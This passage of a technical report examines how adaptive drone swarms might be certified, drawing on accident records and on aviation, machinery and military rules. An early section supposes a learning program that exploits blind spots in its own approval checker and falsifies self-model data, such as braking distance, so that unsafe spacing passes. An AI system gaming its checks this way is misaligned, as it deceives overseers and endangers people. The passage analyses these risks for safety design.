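A serious objection to shortening this process is that a system shouldn't approve its own changes. Fisher and colleagues themselves define certification as a decision by an independent body. If the same program proposes and evaluates a change, one mistake can affect both steps. Drones that underestimate the airflow from their neighbours' rotors would propose flying too close together and then approve it. A learning program rewarded for faster inspection will also tend to exploit whatever the approval check misses.

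Defenders of onboard approval can reply that the checker needn't learn. An independent body can approve a fixed checker once, and the learning program cannot change it. Fisher and colleagues point out that such checkers can be easier to verify than the whole system because they are simpler. *SOTER* (2018), a programming framework, puts safety checks around uncertified drone controllers. Its surveillance drone must never hit an obstacle or crash because of a low battery.

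Preventing the learning program from modifying the checker is a good safeguard as long as the program also cannot modify the information the checker uses. In the design by Fisher and colleagues, the system keeps updating its self-model. If the learning program could write to that model, it could record a braking distance of 30 centimetres for a drone that needs 50, and even a sound checker would approve spacing that is too small.

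Even a checker that is rarely wrong will eventually pass an unsafe change if the swarm proposes enough of them. The authority could limit how many changes the swarm may propose before a person reviews them.

A fixed checker can decide whether a change stays within approved bounds, but it is much less suited to deciding whether the bounds should move. In the spacing example, it could have rejected a spacing of 1.1 metres by adding up the known margins. But it would have accepted 1.15 metres in light wind, with a calculated 4 centimetres to spare, because its figures omitted the effect of the rotors until someone thought to measure it.

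## Records from operating fleets and adaptive aircraft

Operating a fleet can reveal hazards that its developers overlooked, so an assessor will want to know how earlier fleets have fared. The public record relevant to adaptive swarms covers large fleets that did not learn and single aircraft that did.

### Five hundred drones over Lake Eola

On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched a show of about 500 drones from the edge of a lake in Orlando, Florida, under an FAA waiver. Some of them collided shortly after take-off and fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

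The drones followed choreographed paths and did not learn during the show. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the probable cause of the accident was the pilot's failure to centre the show over the launch site, according to a local news account of the final report, WDBO's *NTSB* (2026). The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, some of which crossed during take-off.

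Investigators found three other errors:

- The pilot had entered the show's heading wrongly, by about 7 degrees. A turn of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. In Orlando, the misalignment brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.
- Twelve days earlier, the company had cut the buffer on its geofence, the virtual boundary around the show, from 5 metres to 1. The pilot's laptop still had the old setting, which left less room between the boundary and the audience.
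- When someone adjusted the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.

Nobody independently checked these settings before launch, but the pilot removed two drones that failed to start properly. If they were the two that had missed the update, no drones flew with mismatched settings.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, which relied largely on what the pilot and the company told investigators, gave a somewhat different account. It mentioned a file of final flight paths that had never reached the drones. An assessor who uses accident records should therefore check whether a final report has replaced the preliminary one.

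FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) gives the flight data for a drone that hit a boy. The drone climbed to about 42 metres, fell after an impact, reached 106 km/h and crossed the geofence. Its last recorded speed was about 72 km/h. A geofence can't stop a drone that has lost control, because the drone can't respond to a command to turn back. The distance to the crowd therefore has to allow for how far the drone might fly or fall.

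The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show because he or she judged that pausing it and recovering them in mid-air would be more dangerous. They landed safely. A safety case that relies on an operator pressing "stop" would have to show that stopping is safe at every point in the mission.

Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, independent checks and locked flight settings. A drone show can lock its settings because none of them has to change during the flight. The bridge drones have to change their spacing, so their operator could lock only the limits on spacing and would need to check the actual spacing during flight.

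### Three robots in a warehouse

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where robots collect groceries by driving over a grid above the storage bins. In a statement quoted in Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse*, Ocado said the fire appeared to have started when three robots collided.

The London Fire Brigade sent 15 fire engines and around 100 firefighters (London Fire Brigade, 2021). About 800 staff had left the building before the crews arrived, and there were no reported injuries. The crews took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. The brigade still listed the cause as under investigation on 17 July, so the account of a collision comes from the company, not an official finding.

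The account also does not explain why the robots collided. A broken wheel, a lost message and faulty traffic software would each need a different remedy. The account gives no sign that the robots had learned a new behaviour, and a central system directs their movements, so the Erith collision is weak evidence about adaptive swarms.

The Ocado warehouse fire shows that the harm from a collision can depend more on what follows than on the impact. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* describes limited damage but thousands of cancelled orders at a site that handled up to 150,000 orders a week. A hazard analysis that treats contact between two small robots as minor would miss the risk of such a fire.

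### Robot swarms in mock towns

The largest documented field tests of swarms come from OFFSET, a programme that the US military research agency DARPA began in 2017. Robots searched mock towns for printed tags that stood for people, bombs and information. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last exercise, at Fort Campbell. Two teams, led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, built the swarms.

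| | Northrop Grumman | Raytheon BBN |
|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 274 | 183, after planning for at least 250 |
| Aircraft | 177 | 139 |
| Ground robots | 97 | 44 |
| Robots reported under one operator | 174 | 130, plus 30 simulated |

The Raytheon BBN fleet figures come from *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), and the operator figure comes from Army Recognition's *Raytheon Intelligence & Space demonstrates drone swarm control solution* (2022).

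Neither swarm learned during the missions. Operators chose tactics, such as searching the outside of a building, from libraries that engineers had written, and the robots planned their own routes. In the Northrop Grumman swarm, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), each robot's basic actions were state machines.

People could still change the behaviour quickly through a separate update. During the final exercise, the Northrop Grumman team wanted drones with low batteries to land near a chosen recovery point instead of wherever was clear. They wrote the new tactic and tested it in simulation within two hours, then used it on more than 70 drones the same day. The team could install software on 50 robots in 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, updating 174 robots would take 17 to 52 minutes, and if robots kept working during the update, the fleet would run a mix of old and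 new software.

The main failures were more basic than problems with adaptation. Sensing and positioning errors kept the ground robots from entering buildings, so the team mostly took part in only the first of the mission's four phases. Some robots hit obstacles and needed repairs. When one failed at a task, others had to take over or the commander had to change the plan. The team also noticed that robots of the same model behaved differently from one another, which is a problem for a safety argument that generalises from tests on a few robots to the rest.

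The phrase "one operator" also leaves out many people. The Northrop Grumman operator worked with a commander, a field officer and an engineer who watched the robots' condition, and another eight or nine people handled logistics and safety. In the Raytheon BBN swarm, people changed the drones' batteries. Someone also had to wait for many of the drones that the exercise had put out of action to land, then walk through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them.

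*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated the workload of Raytheon BBN's two commanders from wearable sensors and a model of visual demands. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about 32 minutes out of 17 hours at one estimate every five seconds. Both commanders had helped develop the system, so ordinary operators might find it harder.

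According to IEEE Spectrum, a commander was overloaded mostly when they had to create several new tactics or check which vehicles were available. Requiring a person to approve each change a swarm makes could also cause overload, because the requests would probably arrive when conditions were changing and the commander was already busy.

### Two aircraft that did adapt

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew from dense air to the edge of space. A control surface movement that barely turns the aircraft in thin air can tear it apart in dense air, so the controller has to change its gain, the amount it moves the surface for a given error. The third X-15 had an adaptive system, the MH-96, which raised the gain until the aircraft oscillated slightly and then lowered it. The system retuned a parameter in flight but did not learn a new policy.

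On 15 November 1967, during this aircraft's 65th flight, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system and added to the workload of the pilot, Michael Adams. The plane drifted off its heading near the top of its climb, at about 81 kilometres. Adams apparently misread an instrument and turned the plane further off course, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

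The plane came out of the spin upside down in a steep dive. The adaptive system then began a sustained oscillation that kept it from lowering the gain as the air grew denser. The plane pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke up, killing Adams.

NASA's accident board attributed the loss of control to distraction, misread instruments and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance as a contributing factor. The adaptive system therefore did not start the accident, but it removed what may have been the last chance to recover. The system's 64 earlier flights without such a loss would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the loss rate was below about 4.6% per flight. None of those flights included conditions like those after the spin.

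The ground crew could not see the plane's heading, and the board recommended giving them a display of it. The operator of an adaptive swarm would need a similar display of the changes the drones make to themselves, since a drone can look normal from outside while a setting drifts.

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with neural networks that learned in flight. At first, a network estimated how the aircraft's aerodynamics were changing without affecting the controls, so engineers could compare its estimates with flight data before relying on them. In later flights, another network corrected the control commands directly. The team simulated damage, such as a jam in one half of the horizontal tail, by altering the commands to the control surfaces, and compared flights with and without adaptation.

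The pilot could switch back to conventional controls, and engineers on the ground monitored both the airframe loads and the adaptation. The project reported no major incident and found both strengths and weaknesses in the method. This is good evidence that a careful team can test a learning controller in a piloted aircraft. However, the project used only one aircraft and made too few flights to establish an accident rate.

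The bridge operator could copy the first stage by letting each drone's learning program propose actions without carrying them out. The record would be less informative than it was for the F-15, because neighbouring drones would still be reacting to the drone's old behaviour. If the program proposed passing closer to a pier, the operator would not learn how the other 19 drones would respond.

### No documented civil fleet that learns by itself

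A search up to December 2026 found no documented civil fleet that changes its own policy in service without a separate update step. It also found no official accident report from 2025 or 2026 on a swarm that was learning at the time. The robot fleets in earlier sections that pooled their experience relied on a central program to send out new versions. Companies may be running adaptive fleets without publishing the details, so the lack of records is weak evidence of how safe such fleets would be.

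Recent accident reports mostly concern single drones. UKNIP's *Police Drone Plunges 380ft onto Residential Street in Nottinghamshire* (2026) describes a June 2026 crash in which a motor arm folded in flight. Nobody was hurt. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the operator's checklist did not require the pilot to confirm before every flight that the arms were locked. It had investigated three similar crashes of the same model in 2021.

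Investigators could connect the four crashes because the same part had failed each time. A learned behaviour has no part number to match across accidents. If two drones in different fleets each learned to brake too late, their learned weights would differ, and the accidents might look unrelated unless someone compared how the drones had behaved.

### Why there is no simple accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as missions or flight hours. Even the count can be uncertain. FOX 35 Orlando reports that the pilot lost control of 43 drones. However, the operator and the police recovered 43 between them, and another five are believed to have fallen into the lake, which would bring the total to 48.

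Exposure is even harder to measure. The Orlando pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years, but one serious accident in 300 shows would be a biased estimate of the rate, because this pilot's record became public through the accident and pilots with 300 uneventful shows are left out. A fair rate would need the number of shows by every operator, including those that never made the news.

The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. The accident could count as one failure in one show, or as more than 40 lost drones out of about 500. The Northrop Grumman team's 174 robots would total 609 robot-hours if they all worked for the full 3.5 hours, but drones spend part of a mission on the ground with flat batteries. The team described collisions with the surroundings as "occasional", which is too vague to calculate a rate from.

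Near misses would provide more data, but many go unnoticed. If two bridge drones pass 90 centimetres apart, they leave no wreckage, and the operator may not notice. If Sky Elements used the laptop with the old geofence setting for other shows in the 12 days before the accident, those shows also had a reduced safety area, but nothing happened to draw attention to it. A fleet that logs problems automatically will tend to look more dangerous than one that relies on people to report them, because it records more of them.

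Software changes make the average violation rate misleading. Suppose the bridge fleet breaks the 1-metre rule three times in 1,000 missions. If all three violations happened in the last 100 missions, after the drones had learned a new way to pass one another, the rate for the current behaviour is closer to 3 in 100 than 3 in 1,000.

Splitting the record by version avoids this but leaves little data for each one. For example, thirty missions without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

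### What a useful log would record

In Orlando, each drone recorded its flight on a memory card, and 42 of the cards went to the NTSB's laboratory. The cards in the drones that ended up in the lake were lost. A swarm should therefore also send its most important records to the ground or to neighbouring drones during flight.

Suppose bridge drones 7 and 8 come within 90 centimetres of each other beside a pier. An investigator would need at least these records:

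| Record | What the investigator might find |
|---|---|
| Behaviour version, including settings learned since take-off | Drone 7 had reduced its target spacing, but drone 8 had not |
| Local observations and their estimated accuracy | Drone 7 measured the gap as 1.2 metres |
| Messages sent and received, with times | Drone 8's last position report was two seconds old |
| Overrides by the safety filter or a person, with reasons | The filter told drone 7 to brake too late |

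Each record lets the investigator rule out some explanations. Without the observations, for example, the investigator couldn't tell whether drone 7 had accepted a dangerous gap or measured it wrongly.

The recorded times have to agree across the fleet. If two drones approach each other at 1.33 metres per second and their clocks differ by half a second, an investigator could misjudge the gap by 67 centimetres. The records could also show a drone braking before it received the warning that made it brake.

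A version number is enough to identify a frozen model, but a drone that keeps learning has a new version after every update. A network with 100,000 weights takes up about 400 kilobytes. Saving it every second for a 20-minute mission would need about 480 megabytes per drone, which fits on a memory card but is too much for a weak radio link. Alternatively, the drone could save its starting weights and everything that went into each update, including any random numbers, so that an engineer could recalculate the policy later. The developer would have to test this recalculation before an accident, because a small difference between the drone's computer and the engineer's could produce a different policy.

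The log should cover ordinary missions as well as failures. It would then supply the missing exposure data, including flight time and close encounters for each version, and an assessor could see whether the filter intervened more often after a change. A recorder that starts only when something goes wrong can't provide that comparison and may miss the earlier update that caused the failure.

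## What aviation, machinery and military rules require

A developer with complete logs and a sound safety case still needs an authority's permission to let drones adapt while operating. Four kinds of document affect whether the authority will give it. Binding law applies to everyone within its scope. A proposed rule shows how the law may change, but it can be revised before adoption. Guidance explains what evidence an authority expects. A voluntary standard is a method agreed on by an industry group, and it can become hard to avoid once authorities accept it. For example, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) notes that both the FAA and EASA accept DO-178C, an industry standard, as the means of compliance for airborne software.

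Most statements ruling out learning in flight appear in proposals, guidance and draft standards. Binding aviation law barely addresses it, but gives authorities enough discretion to refuse to approve it.

### EASA's first proposed rules on AI

EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI, on 10 November 2025. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them under human oversight (Level 2). According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the proposal includes supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data.

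The proposal was not yet law in autumn 2026. Public comments closed in March, and as of 10 September EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). EASA plans a second proposal to connect the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, so a drone operator would not learn exactly what to submit from the first one alone.

In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA states that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. It expects developers to train models offline and to install new versions through a controlled, documented process. Elsewhere in the article, EASA says the restriction applies to "safety-related AI systems", which could include a drone that has no certificate. Both statements describe a proposal, and the wording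 of the final rules will determine which systems are covered.

In the meantime, an aircraft that needs a certificate still has to get one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA handles early AI projects through special conditions and similar documents, which are written for a single project and draw on the agency's guidance. That guidance has no legal force of its own, and EASA calls it neither definitive nor detailed, but an applicant whose drones learn in flight would have to persuade the agency that wrote it.

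### Reinforcement learning in the 2026 guidance

In June 2026 EASA released a draft of its next guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper, for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. It announced no change to its position on learning in service.

Adding reinforcement learning to the guidance does not by itself permit a system to keep learning during operation. A developer can finish the training before take-off and freeze the network, or let the same algorithm keep changing it during flight. Guidance for checking a frozen network would not show an assessor how to check one that is still changing.

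The addition of Level 3 may matter more to swarms. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described Level 3 to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities as automated operation with limited or no human intervention in real time. One person watching 20 drones could hardly judge each change in spacing before it happened. Such a fleet would fall outside the November 2025 proposal if EASA classed it as Level 3, even if all its models were frozen.

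### The draft standard for machine learning in aircraft

EUROCAE and SAE International, two bodies that write aviation standards, have a joint draft standard on machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Conventional software assurance traces each piece of code back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for a single weight in a neural network. The draft is meant to fill this gap by adding a process for the data, the training and the trained model, which it connects to existing standards for the rest of the aircraft.

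SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft standard that, as of August 2025, covered crewed and uncrewed aircraft but only non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning. Aviation's five assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The draft went only up to C, for failures classed as major, so a developer can't use the standard if the safety assessment assigns level A or B.

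The draft would treat different parts of a bridge drone differently:

| Part of the drone | Within the August 2025 scope? |
|---|---|
| A frozen network trained on labelled photographs to detect cracks | Yes, up to level C |
| A frozen network trained by rewards to choose spacing | No, because of the training method |
| A network that keeps learning to detect cracks in flight | No, because it adapts |
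| A hand-written collision filter | No need for it, since ordinary software standards apply |

The drafting group has left reinforcement learning to a second edition, so the first edition would not cover a spacing policy trained that way, even if it were frozen and no longer changed in service.

The group had aimed to publish the first edition in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from one ballot alone. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A separate report on reinforcement learning is planned for 30 June 2027. It is titled a "gap analysis", so developers can expect a list of what is missing before they get a method.

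Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that EASA worries the standard will arrive too late for its rulemaking. They say the FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they install.

### The FAA starts from single projects

The FAA has not written detailed rules for learned AI, which stays fixed in service, or for learning AI, which keeps learning. It settles new questions project by project in "issue papers", which record what evidence it will accept.

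Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, went through this process with a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins gave the FAA details of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The function was only level D, the second-lowest level, and the FAA made no allowance for its being a small part of a larger system.

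According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the trained model, such as its expected error, the level of confidence, and the sensitivity of its output to small changes in the input. Applicants must then show that the installed system meets those requirements. The developer of the bridge drones might require a gap-measuring network to have an average error of at most 3 centimetres, rising by no more than 1 centimetre when the light changes slightly. If the network changes its weights on the next flight, both measurements will describe the earlier model, not the one in use.

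The FAA's preference for evidence about the installed model therefore suits a learning swarm poorly. The FAA criticises the draft standard's emphasis on process, but that emphasis would suit such a swarm better in one respect, because the learning procedure is among the few things that stay the same. However, the FAA does not yet accept any method of assuring the learning itself.

The FAA sees small drones as a good place to gain experience, since society accepts more risk from them than from airliners. It suggests that level D may be appropriate for a small-drone system whose failure could lead to loss of control. The draft standard's limit of level C may therefore not restrict the bridge developer much.

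### Reasons for excluding learning in flight

Aviation's usual measures of test coverage do not work even for frozen neural networks, which stay fixed after training. A software tester normally checks that the tests have exercised every branch of the code. Almost every part of a neural network is active on every input, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. Authorities are still working out what should replace this measure, and a network that changes in flight would add another problem.

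The draft standard excludes online learning for a similar reason, to limit the risk from a technology that is new to aviation. It treats an installed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, so it has no category for a model that was correct when it was qualified but may have changed since.

Adaptation also complicates responsibility. The FAA insists that the designer, never the AI, is responsible for how a system performs. Suppose 20 drones leave the factory with the same policy and learn for a season on one operator's bridges. If two of them then collide, the designer is responsible for policies that nobody at the company has seen. Those policies were shaped by experience from an operator who had no part in the design. Approved updates avoid this problem because the designer releases each version.

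The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical use. This objection isn't limited to systems that learn online, but a policy that has changed since its last inspection would be even harder to follow.

### The case for bounded adaptation

A frozen policy also has risks, because its training data may not include the wind under a particular bridge or the effects of a worn motor. In the *Neural-Fly* wind tests, a drone with a conventional controller drifted more than twice as far as one with a controller that adapted in flight. If drifting farther makes a collision more likely, a rule that forbids this adaptation could make the drones less safe.

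Updates from the ground are also slow. The FAA notes that the need to assure each new version limits how often a developer can release one. If the drones misjudge the airflow beside piers and assuring a fix takes six weeks, the operator has to ground them, keep them away from piers or accept the risk during that time.

The boundary between learning and ordinary control is also unclear. On a literal reading, the FAA's definition of learning AI includes the few coefficients that *Neural-Fly* adjusts, although adjusting them is a much smaller problem than adjusting a whole network. Nobody proposes to ban conventional autopilots, which also correct for steady errors by building up an adjustment in flight.

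A more useful test would be whether the developer's evidence covers every setting the system can reach. If a drone picks a spacing between 1.2 and 1.6 metres, the assessor has already considered every version it can produce, provided the evidence covers mixed settings across the fleet. That condition is hard to meet because a mixture of spacings can be unsafe even when each drone is within its bounds, so the developer would also need a rule for the whole line of drones.

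With such a rule, there is a strong case for letting swarms adjust a few bounded parameters while operating, and this kind of adaptation deserves its own route to approval. The case for letting them learn whole new policies in flight is weak for now, because neither proofs nor tests can yet cover what a network might learn.

### Approving the drone and authorising the flight

Certifying a design and authorising an operation are separate decisions. A design certificate covers the aircraft wherever it flies within its limits. An operational authorisation covers a particular use, such as inspecting a bridge with the road closed, and can rely for safety on fences, procedures and trained staff as well as on the drone.

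EU law divides drone flights into three categories. Flights in the open category need no prior permission but must keep to strict limits. Those in the specific category usually need an authorisation from a national aviation authority. The certified category covers the highest-risk flights, such as those carrying passengers, and requires a certified aircraft. A fleet that sets its own spacing would normally belong in the specific category.

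Applicants there commonly use SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which an international group of aviation authorities developed. The operator works through these steps:

1. Describe the operation, including the area, the height and the drones.
2. Find the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below.
3. Find the air risk class from the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
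4. Combine them into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL.
5. Show that the operation meets the safety objectives for that level, which cover design, maintenance, training and procedures.

Suppose the bridge drones are less than 1 metre across, fly at no more than 25 metres per second and have a low but real chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Before any credit for protective measures, version 2.5 of the method gives these results:

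| People below | Ground risk class | SAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None except those involved, in a controlled area | 1 | II |
| Fewer than 500 per square kilometre | 4 | III |
| Fewer than 5,000 per square kilometre | 5 | IV |
| Fewer than 50,000 per square kilometre | 6 | V |

The operator can therefore greatly reduce the requirements by closing the road and the riverbank. At SAIL II, the national authority can accept a declaration for much of the design evidence. At SAIL IV, EASA normally verifies the design itself, and at SAIL V and VI the drone needs a type certificate. If people can't walk under the bridge, EASA's view of online learning may therefore not decide whether the operation is approved.

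SORA was not designed around swarms. Its ground risk table uses the size and speed of one drone, but a shared fault in a learned policy could bring down several at once. It covers harm to people on the ground and to other aircraft, so if two of the operator's own drones collide above a closed road, SORA mainly addresses the risk from falling debris. The 1-metre rule would have to come from the operator's own safety case or from a condition the authority adds.

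The operator has to apply for an updated authorisation after a significant change to the operation or to the protective measures listed in the authorisation, but some software can change without one. For example, an update would probably not be needed if a drone learned to photograph the joints in a different order, but it would be if the authorisation relied on a minimum spacing of 1.2 metres and the drones changed it to 1.15 metres.

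### One operator and many drones in the United States

The FAA's rules for small drones (part 107) forbid one person from piloting more than one drone at a time. An operator can apply for a waiver by showing that the flight will be safe under the waiver's conditions.

Drones under part 107 weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and need no airworthiness certificate. The FAA may ask a waiver applicant about software, but it doesn't separately approve the design. As a result, 20 drones that adjust their own spacing could fly with less formal scrutiny of their design than Collins's altitude adviser received, even though the adviser can't move the aircraft. The difference makes some sense because an airliner carries many people, but it means the quality of the drone assessment depends heavily on what the applicant discloses.

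In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new part 108 for flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet accepted standards, and companies would take on much of the responsibility that now rests with individual pilots. A permit for aerial surveying would allow up to 25 active drones, enough for the bridge fleet. That limit concerns only fleet size, so an applicant could not treat it as approval for the drones to learn.

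### Ground robots that change their own behaviour

Different rules apply to swarms on the ground. The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive from 20 January 2027, would cover the cloakroom robots or a swarm in a warehouse. It excludes means of transport by air, so it has little effect on the bridge drones.

The regulation mentions "self-evolving behaviour" and allows it under conditions. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment the hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if the change could create a hazard. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

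These conditions are, in effect, legally binding bounds on adaptation. The cloakroom robots would be allowed to learn better routes between the coat racks, but not to go faster than 0.25 metres per second near a visitor if the manufacturer's risk assessment relied on that limit.

Safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning face a stricter procedure, in which an independent body examines the type, checks the individual machine or approves the manufacturer's full quality system. Because the procedure applies to the learned safety function, a robot that learns its routes but has a conventional emergency stop may avoid it. This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learning out of the safety layer. It is less clear whether a frozen network counts as "self-evolving", because machine learning produced it but it no longer evolves.

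If software performs a safety function, the machine must also be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and that data must be kept for a year.

### Changes planned in advance under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to providing a legal route for continued learning. A high-risk AI system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But changes to a system that keeps learning in service don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, described them in the technical documentation and included them in the initial assessment.

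A provider could document a permitted range for each parameter, the learning procedure and the tests for the worst combinations. Writing only that "the robots will improve their policy" would not make every later policy a planned change, because the documentation has to describe the changes in detail and explain how the system will continue to comply. The Act also requires providers to address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort the data it later learns from. For example, drones that avoid a pier after a near miss would collect no more data there, so they would never learn that a passing gust had caused the danger.

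Drones get little direct benefit from the Act's exemption for planned changes. For products under EU aviation law, including unmanned aircraft, the Act works mostly through the aviation rules. When the Commission writes those rules, it must take into account the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III, Section 2, and EASA presents its proposal as a response to that section. Section 2 includes the duty to deal with feedback loops, but the exemption for planned changes is in Section 5. EASA could adopt a similar exemption, but the Act does not require it to.

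The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its original timetable applied the high-risk rules from August 2026 to a list of sensitive uses and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The original dates are therefore unreliable, and a manufacturer of ground robots has to plan from the current consolidated text. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes.

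### Retesting armed systems

Directive 3000.09 sets Pentagon policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 edition binds the department but is not a statute, and it doesn't cover unarmed drones. It requires realistic testing before use. After the initial operational tests, any further change to the system requires new verification and testing to make sure critical safety features still work.

Part of this is a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to check whether a change has broken anything. The testers also have to identify new operating states and changes in how the system moves between states. Each new or revised state needs further testing as appropriate, and the whole system may need new operational tests if the transitions have changed.

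For a swarm controlled by state machines, testers can compare the old and new versions and list the differences. They can't list a neural network's changes in behaviour this way, and a small change in its weights could alter what it does in situations that nobody thinks to retest. The directive makes no exception for changes caused by learning. Under a strict reading, an armed swarm that learned during a mission would need testing after each change, before anyone relied on the new behaviour, which would rule out most learning in flight.

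Ordinary updates could also make the rule hard to follow. In DARPA's OFFSET exercise, engineers gave unarmed robots a new tactic within a day. A commander who wanted to do the same with an armed swarm would need automated regression tests ready in advance, and testers would still have to decide whether the new tactic required testing the whole swarm.

### The 20 bridge drones

Suppose the operator wants to inspect the same kind of bridge in Europe and the United States, with the road closed. The likely treatment depends on how the drones change:

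| Change | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between a line and a grid | Describe and test both formations and the switch | Describe both in the waiver application |
| Retuning spacing between 1.2 and 1.6 metres | Possible at a low SAIL if the authority accepts the range; uncertain for a certified drone | Possible under a waiver; uncertain for a certified aircraft |
| Installing a frozen policy trained by rewards | Possible, but the first edition of ED-324 will not cover the training | Possible, with evidence for each version |
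| Learning a new policy in flight | Contrary to EASA's stated position | A research topic for the FAA |
| Writing new plans without human review | Probably Level 3, outside EASA's 2025 proposal | No accepted method of assurance |

The operator's best chance of approval is to ask for the smallest change that makes the drones more useful. The application would describe a frozen policy, a fixed collision filter, a spacing range and a rule for the whole line that stops drones from widening their gaps when others have no room. ASTM F3269 could help structure the evidence for the filter. The operator would ask the authority to approve the spacing range, so that adjustments within it need no further permission.

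Any other learning would happen on the ground, and the developer would release the results as tested updates. If a new version changed a condition of the authorisation, the operator would apply again before installing it.

Opening the road would disrupt this plan in Europe even if the software stayed the same. In a district with a few thousand people per square kilometre, the operation would move from SAIL II to SAIL IV unless protective measures lowered the level, and EASA would normally examine the design. It would then review the spacing range that a national authority had accepted above an empty road. Because EASA has so far declined to accept learning in service, the operator would have to argue that choosing a number between 1.2 and 1.6 isn't learning.

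## Open interfaces, shared behaviour formats and proprietary software

The bridge operator may want to use drones from two makers in the same fleet, or to replace one maker's software with another's. Either plan needs common standards. Most existing standards specify how machines exchange information but leave each maker to decide how its machine chooses what to do. A certifier has to understand both the exchange of information and the way each machine makes its choices.

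### Four things a standard can fix

| What the standard fixes | Example from the bridge | Existing efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Drone 7 broadcasts its position and speed | A-GRA, VDA 5050 |
| Tasks | Inspect span 3, then return | VDA 5050, IEEE 1872.1 |
| Behaviour | Move away if a neighbour is within 1.5 metres | SCXML, behaviour-tree files |
| Evidence | Results of gust tests on version 12 | ED-324/ARP6983, still a draft |

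German industry associations developed VDA 5050 for driverless vehicles in factories and warehouses. A central controller sends each vehicle a route with actions such as picking up a load, and the vehicle reports its position, battery level and errors. The maker decides how the vehicle steers and brakes. Because VDA 5050 relies on a central controller, it suits a warehouse fleet better than a swarm.

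Two machines can exchange a message correctly and still interpret it differently. Suppose one maker measures the gap between two bridge drones from centre to centre and another measures it from edge to edge. If the drones are 40 centimetres wide, a reported gap of 1.2 metres could mean 80 centimetres of free air or 1.2 metres. The engineering association IEEE publishes formal vocabularies, called ontologies, to prevent such misunderstandings. IEEE 1872, from 2015, defines general terms for robots and groups of robots, IEEE 1872.2 adds terms for autonomous robots, and IEEE 1872.1 covers how to represent tasks. Even when makers use the same name for a task, their robots can carry it out differently.

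Formats also exist for the behaviour itself. The World Wide Web Consortium published SCXML, a format for state machines, in 2015. For behaviour trees, many developers use the XML files of an open-source library called BehaviorTree.CPP. But a readable file may depend on code that nobody outside the company can read. A tree might contain an action called "move away from neighbour" while a separate compiled program controls the movement. A reviewer can see when the drone starts to move away, but not how fast it goes or in which direction.

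PYRAMID, a UK Ministry of Defence initiative, divides an aircraft's mission system into components with defined responsibilities, so that an engineer can replace one and keep the rest. It doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. *Over £2 million awarded to support the adoption of PYRAMID* (sUAS News, 2026) reports that four organisations won funding to use it. One, Auterion, plans to adapt its swarm software, Nemyx. Another, FLYBY Technology, hopes to be the first to use PYRAMID in a flying combat platform, so there is little experience to judge it by.

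### How A-GRA separates the mission from the flying

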